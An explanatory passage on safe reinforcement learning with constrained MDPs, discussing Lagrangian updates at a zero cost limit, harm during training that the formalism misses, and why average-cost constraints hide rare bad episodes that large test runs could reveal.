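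Training an agent to meet the constraint is harder than writing it down. With a limit of zero, the standard update for the Lagrange multiplier becomes $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta J_c$, which can never reduce $\lambda$. One bad episode late in training raises the penalty permanently, and the agent may eventually stop attempting the task. The agent also has to observe any variable the designer adds to the state. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from their double-pendulum agent, it became too cautious and did much worse at the task.

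The CMDP formalism itself does not address harm during learning, because it constrains a policy, not the training run that produces it. Changing the cost function or the limit does not alter that, so a designer who cares about accidents during training needs a separate requirement for the training run. The formalism also misses harms that the cost function leaves out, because it takes that function as given. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem with its reward.

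The plain average has practical advantages. It needs one agreed number, whereas a chance constraint or CVaR needs two, and it gave researchers a common target. Rare events also take more testing to measure. The uneven robot has a 35% chance of showing no bad episodes in ten test episodes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* used 10,000 test episodes for each method.

Computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid such tests. *CRAX* can simulate about a million steps of its Point Goal task per second on one high-end GPU, so 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about ten seconds. Researchers could then publish the full distribution of episode costs beside the average, so that readers could tell the uneven robot from the steady one.
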